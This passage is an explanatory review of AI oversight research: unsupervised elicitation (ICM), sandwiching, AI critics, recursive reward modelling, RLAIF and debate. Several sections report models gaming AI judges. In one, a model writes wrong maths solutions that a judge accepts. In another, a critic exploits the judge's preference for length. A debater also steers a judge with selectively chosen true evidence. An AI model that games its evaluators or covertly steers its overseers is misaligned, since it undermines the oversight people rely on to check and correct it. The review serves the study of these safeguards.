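P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. To calculate it, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and sums the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose there are four claims. If the labels follow a concept the model recognises, it might give each label a 90% probability, so P is 4 · ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If they follow no pattern it recognises and it gives each 50%, P is about −2.77. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels highly predictable, and the count of contradictions is meant to rule this out. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and two answers can't each be better than the other.

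There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims involved and choose the one with the highest score.
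4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search recover from early mistakes. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept on the first iteration but about 2% on the thousandth. Developers then fine-tune the model on the labels ICM found, or put them in its prompt as examples.

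Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at judging maths solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on one person's judgement per pair. The correct answer in that test was the majority view of four people, so ICM was better at predicting which reply people agree on, which may not be the better reply.

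### A task on which the model beats people

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task that models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task was to identify which one the man wrote. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time with ICM's labels, about the same as with correct labels, but the annotators' labels did not bring out this ability.

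Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that ICM had less room to improve accuracy on this task. In their tests, the model was right about 75% of the time with no examples and 78% with correctly labelled ones. The original experiment had reported about 65% with no examples. They aren't sure why the results differ, but the original prompts ended in a stray space that may have hurt performance. They also found that a method that needs much less compute, in which the model labels some claims and is then shown its most confident or consistent labels as examples, did as well as giving it correctly labelled examples.

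They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On the blog posts, the accuracy of its labels peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. On the helpfulness task, accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to 46%. The ICM team confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar problems. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, knowing when to stop training would have required correct labels. So the blog-post result is good evidence that a model can know more than its human supervisors, but weaker evidence that ICM can reliably elicit that knowledge.

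### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to have the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant, then did the same with Anthropic's human labels. A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding.

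This comparison relies on another reward model's judgement, so it doesn't measure true quality. When Wen and colleagues tested the two Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. ICM's reward model did better only when the human-labelled one was trained on 512 examples. People also still had to say what they wanted, here the more helpful, harmless and honest answer. They would have to check that the model understood those words as intended.

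ICM can't find a preference the model has no reason to guess. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this taste. ICM did no better than chance. A developer could fix this by describing the preference in the prompt, but only if they already knew about it.

The opposite problem occurs when the model easily finds a wrong concept. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that ICM and similar methods may fail where people hold a consistent but mistaken belief. A human simulator's labels would also be coherent, so coherence alone can't separate what is true from what people would say.

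### Three conditions that cause failures

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, March 2026) tested methods of this kind under less convenient conditions. As a stand-in for ICM, it reused the model's own labels, which takes less compute. It also tested *probes*, which are trained to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones. Some probes learned from unlabelled claims and their negations. Another learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, as a test of easy-to-hard generalisation.

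The first set of tests used data in which something other than truth was prominent. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5. Nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning, even when prompted for factual accuracy. Only a combination of many probes avoided this, but it failed on a similar test with rude comments, where the stand-in for ICM did better.

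The next tests used unbalanced data. A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples and may have no malicious ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the full paper, measures how often a method rates a harmless sequence of commands as safer than a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 75%, because its training used none of the unbalanced data. It reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

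Finally, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as what a government ought to do. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident about the politics as about the maths, or more confident. The stand-in for ICM labelled every politically liberal answer as correct.

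Canavan and colleagues tried combining probes, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled data. Both sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across all three conditions. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they acknowledge that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. The results show that good scores on tidy datasets are weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere, though given these limits they don't establish that ICM itself would fail in the same way.

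### Why nobody might notice

The researchers could see these failures because they had kept correct labels for testing. They also used correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". A developer would not have these labels for a task beyond human ability.

The method's output may not reveal the problem. ICM could give a high score to labels that consistently follow political leaning, because such labels are easy to predict from one another and need not contradict each other. Low confidence would not reveal the problem either, since the methods were confident about questions with no answer. People could check a sample of the labels, but a method that had learned to repeat human beliefs would pass.

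Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. If the method raises no alarm, that could mean either that no system broke the law or that the method doesn't work. They recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. A commenter on the work by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would then apply the smallest fix that passes the latest test. One reply suggested relying more on methods that also pass new tests built by other people.

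## Giving human judges help from AI

People often recognise an error once it is pointed out, even if they would never have found it themselves. An annotator who has never heard of the problem with blank customer numbers can read in a note that one order has no customer number, so the query will return nobody, and then run the query to confirm it. Researchers call methods that supply such help *scalable oversight*. Developers still train the model on people's judgements, but AI assistance should bring those judgements closer to what the same people would want with full knowledge and enough time.

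According to Jan Leike's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), most of these methods rely on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than doing it. If an AI assistant helps evaluate the work, its contribution, such as a list of suspected bugs, should be even easier to evaluate, and a second assistant can help with that.

### Checking whether the help works

Researchers can't measure how much an AI assistant improves people's judgement on a task if they don't know the right answer. In 2021, Cotra proposed a test called *sandwiching*, which uses tasks that the model does better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less expert group judges the work with AI help, and researchers compare their verdicts with the experts'. Bowman and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 with experiments on question answering.

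For example, office staff who don't know SQL could judge the analyst's queries with help from an AI assistant, and database engineers could then check their verdicts. If the staff judge 60% of queries correctly on their own and 75% with the assistant, and the engineers judge 90% correctly, the assistant has closed half of the gap between the staff and the engineers.

Leike points out that this stops working when there are no better experts left to hire. He suggests deliberately adding a flaw to an answer and testing whether judges prefer the original. The altered version is very probably worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was. But the flaws people think of adding may not resemble the ones a model makes. Researchers could also train a model to add flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible.

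### Critics and assistants

The simplest form of help is a model that points out flaws. In 2024, McAleese, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and record each bug. They then used RLHF to train a critic to find such bugs. The critic missed far fewer of them than ChatGPT did, though Leike cautions that the test bugs were the same kind as the training bugs.

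The harder test measured whether the critic helped people tell working programs from faulty ones when they couldn't run the code. People did better with the critic on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. A critic could still help find errors that reviewers miss, such as those in the ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless". But critics also report problems that don't exist, so somebody has to check their reports.

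Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In another experiment, OpenAI trained one model to solve school maths problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell them apart. As this training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, people became less accurate. However, the more readable model solved far fewer problems than it could have.

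*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses assistants trained on easier judgements to help people make harder ones. People might first train an assistant to report which columns of a table contain blanks, since they can easily check its reports. With its help, they could judge database queries well enough to train a second assistant, which could help them judge a whole analysis of lost customers. Each new model learns from people's assisted judgements, whereas in iterated amplification it imitates answers that a person and AI assistants produce together.

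As in iterated amplification, an error at one level can pass to the next. The gap in ability between supervisor and model also matters. Engels and colleagues studied chains in which each system supervises a stronger one, using four games that included debate and finding hidden faults in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate did best for a given gap in ability, but that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

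### Letting a model judge by written rules

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a model judges the answers, and people write the principles it applies, such as Anthropic's constitution. Judgements then take little human time, and people can read and debate the rules without examining every answer. But a rule such as "prefer the query that returns the right customers" helps only if the judging model can tell which query that is.

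AI judges make consistent errors of their own. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but tended to favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and answers they had written themselves.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how a model can learn to exploit an AI judge. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The reward kept rising during training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because the model had learned to write wrong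 solutions that the judge accepted. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right, so a better-worded grading rule would not have solved the problem.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable models argue about an answer, a person or a weaker model decides which one is right, and each debater is trained to win. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

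Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 orders add up to £50,000, the other disagrees, and the judge has no time to add them up. The first debater must split the orders into two halves and give subtotals that add up to £50,000. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, and the opponent picks that half for the next round. After ten rounds, only one order is left, and the judge can look it up. A dishonest debater has to state a new falsehood in every round, but an honest one can give true subtotals each time, so it doesn't matter which half the opponent picks.

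Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the general condition for an answer y to a question x as

∃p₁ ∀r₁ ∃p₂ ∀r₂ … ∃pₙ ∀rₙ : judge(x, p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ) = y.

In words, the first debater has an opening argument p₁ such that, whatever the opponent replies (r₁), the first debater has a further argument p₂, and so on until the judge accepts y. With enough rounds, a judge who can do only quick checks could in theory settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long.

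The opponent in the example wins because it can add up the orders and find the false half. But a debater might defend a false theorem with 1,000 intermediate steps, one of which is wrong, when neither debater can tell which. The opponent may have good reason to believe that the theorem is false, but it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which step is wrong. To the judge, this looks the same as an opponent failing to find a mistake in a long, correct proof.

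This problem is called *obfuscated arguments*. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the false one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) explains that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, but only under certain assumptions about the argument's stability.

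### When debate helps a weaker model judge

In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting the passage rather than from judges checking the arguments better.

Elasky and colleagues therefore tested debate with judges who could see the whole task. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the strong model argues for its own answer and nobody replies. They scored judges on their ability to identify both right and wrong answers, so a judge who approved everything would score badly.

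The last column of the table shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the answer for itself, first for consultancy and then for debate.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
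| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (within noise) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (within noise) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate reduced the share of incorrect answers these judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair. But before relying on debate, developers could test whether the critic is better than the judge at judging answers and whether the judge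 checks the critic's claims.

The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. In the pairings where debate helped, leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts, so a single critique could provide most of the benefit of a full debate with fewer resources.

Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts but didn't train a model on them. Kenton and colleagues did, by adding a critic to the maths experiment in which the model had learned to fool its judge. One model learned to be both solver and critic, and if the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it had fallen. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training with the judge alone. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over the judge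 alone, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

This result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without the limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, and many errors in a 100-page proof might take more than 150 words to explain. With a weaker judge, the model learned to exploit errors faster, but adding a rebuttal compensated for this. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even if they rarely change a judge's verdicts when the debaters haven't been trained to debate.

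### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

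In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single model argued for one statement and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group finished about 9 points ahead, less than its own 16-point gain, because it had started lower. The study's 507 participants were spread across five experiments, so each of these figures comes from a fraction of them.

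Combining judgements helped further. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Developers could train on confident judgements and discard the rest, though this would leave out the questions people found hardest.

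The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be noise. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold false beliefs, debate improved average accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 points for GPT-4o. Many of the AI judges already knew the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. The study therefore doesn't show that people are better at judging debates in general. It also used short factual claims, so the gain may not carry over to long technical arguments. The researchers wrote these claims themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

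### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater can win honestly and still influence what the judge believes about other questions. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose true evidence that points to that cause, even though nobody asked about the cause. The verdict that the bridge is unsafe will be correct, and checking each statement will not reveal a lie.

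They analyse this in a mathematical version of debate, where one debater reports a probability in each of T rounds and an opponent can challenge inaccurate reports. The debater shifts every report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on a fact that is irrelevant to the question. If Δ is small enough, the debater wins almost as often as it would without the shifts. But the information about this fact in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record contains most of it. A hundred rounds can therefore reveal as much as one round with a shift ten times larger, which the opponent would be more likely to catch.

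As a partial remedy, the opponent can also challenge the average error over the last W rounds. Random errors largely cancel out in this average, but a consistent shift does not, so the smallest shift the opponent can detect is proportional to 1/√W. Checking 100 rounds together makes it ten times smaller but gives the judge more work. The remedy works against this particular strategy, and only if the opponent objects. If both debaters wanted the judge to blame poor maintenance, neither would raise a challenge.

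Lechner and colleagues question the usual assumption in debate theory that AI surpasses people because it can do more computation. They think it is more likely to do so by learning facts about the world that people have never learned. In the example with the orders, the judge can look up the last figure. But if a debate about a new drug depends on a pattern that a model has learned from millions of experiments, the judge may have no quick way to check it. They make this argument in the paper's introduction and do not prove it as a theorem.

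Their theorems concern debaters who have to learn what the judge will accept. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct problems where the debaters need to make at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but must make at least on the order of d · k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k rounds. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. With d = 10, a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could therefore cause an error rate on the order of 10%. These are worst cases, and the effect may be much smaller in typical problems, but they show that a judge's occasional errors can do more harm in debate than the same number of wrong labels would in ordinary training.

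### Whether people would notice shared errors

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is optimistic about using AI to supervise AI. He reports that Anthropic's models behaved much better in automated audits by the end of 2025 than they had in May. In these audits, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He calls the audits very imperfect, but their results match other tests and users' impressions.

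He accepts that current methods may fail once people can no longer understand what models do. He plans to stop short of that point and build a model about as good as people at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Alignment researchers could still understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, such a model should be able to as well.

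Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and made little progress. One such task is deciding which research ideas are promising. He thinks developers can partly compensate by having models try many ideas, keep the interesting findings and replicate them many times. Progress on some other research problems can be measured, as in the automated researchers study, where agents worked to raise the performance gap recovered.

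*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no model deliberately sabotages the research. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and hides the fault, the chance that they all miss the fault is at least 10%. Replicating the studies with copies of the same model would not reveal the problem if the copies relied on the same assumption.

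The paper's example of such an assumption is the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues' theory of how training gives an assistant its character. If all ten studies assumed it, they would provide much less evidence than ten independent studies. Human reviewers also share biases, and training for their approval favours the errors they are least likely to catch. Debate and recursive reward modelling can break the assessment into smaller questions, but someone still has to judge how much the answers depend on one another.

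Carro and colleagues found some evidence that mixing models can help with shared errors. They had panels of seven AI judges discuss a question after reading a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement. Models from different companies can still share mistakes if they learned from the same internet text.

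A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* similarly argued that science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model would lose this protection. The commenter added that researchers make judgement calls throughout their work, including which patterns to report and what to plot, so people can't isolate and check each one. Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice and correct for such errors. He thought most of the small judgement calls wouldn't matter much.

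The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people can recognise shared errors in research they can read. Leike's argument is strong for errors that later experiments expose, but weaker for predictions about how a more capable model will behave after release, because the first clear evidence of a mistake might be the harm it causes.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests ways to test this. Researchers could give non-experts AI help on questions where the evidence is interdependent in complicated ways, then compare their conclusions with those of experts. They could also have one model hide errors throughout a collection of papers and see whether people with AI assistants find them. These tests would measure how well people catch errors that somebody already knows about, but they could miss a false assumption shared by everyone, including the people who design the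 tests.
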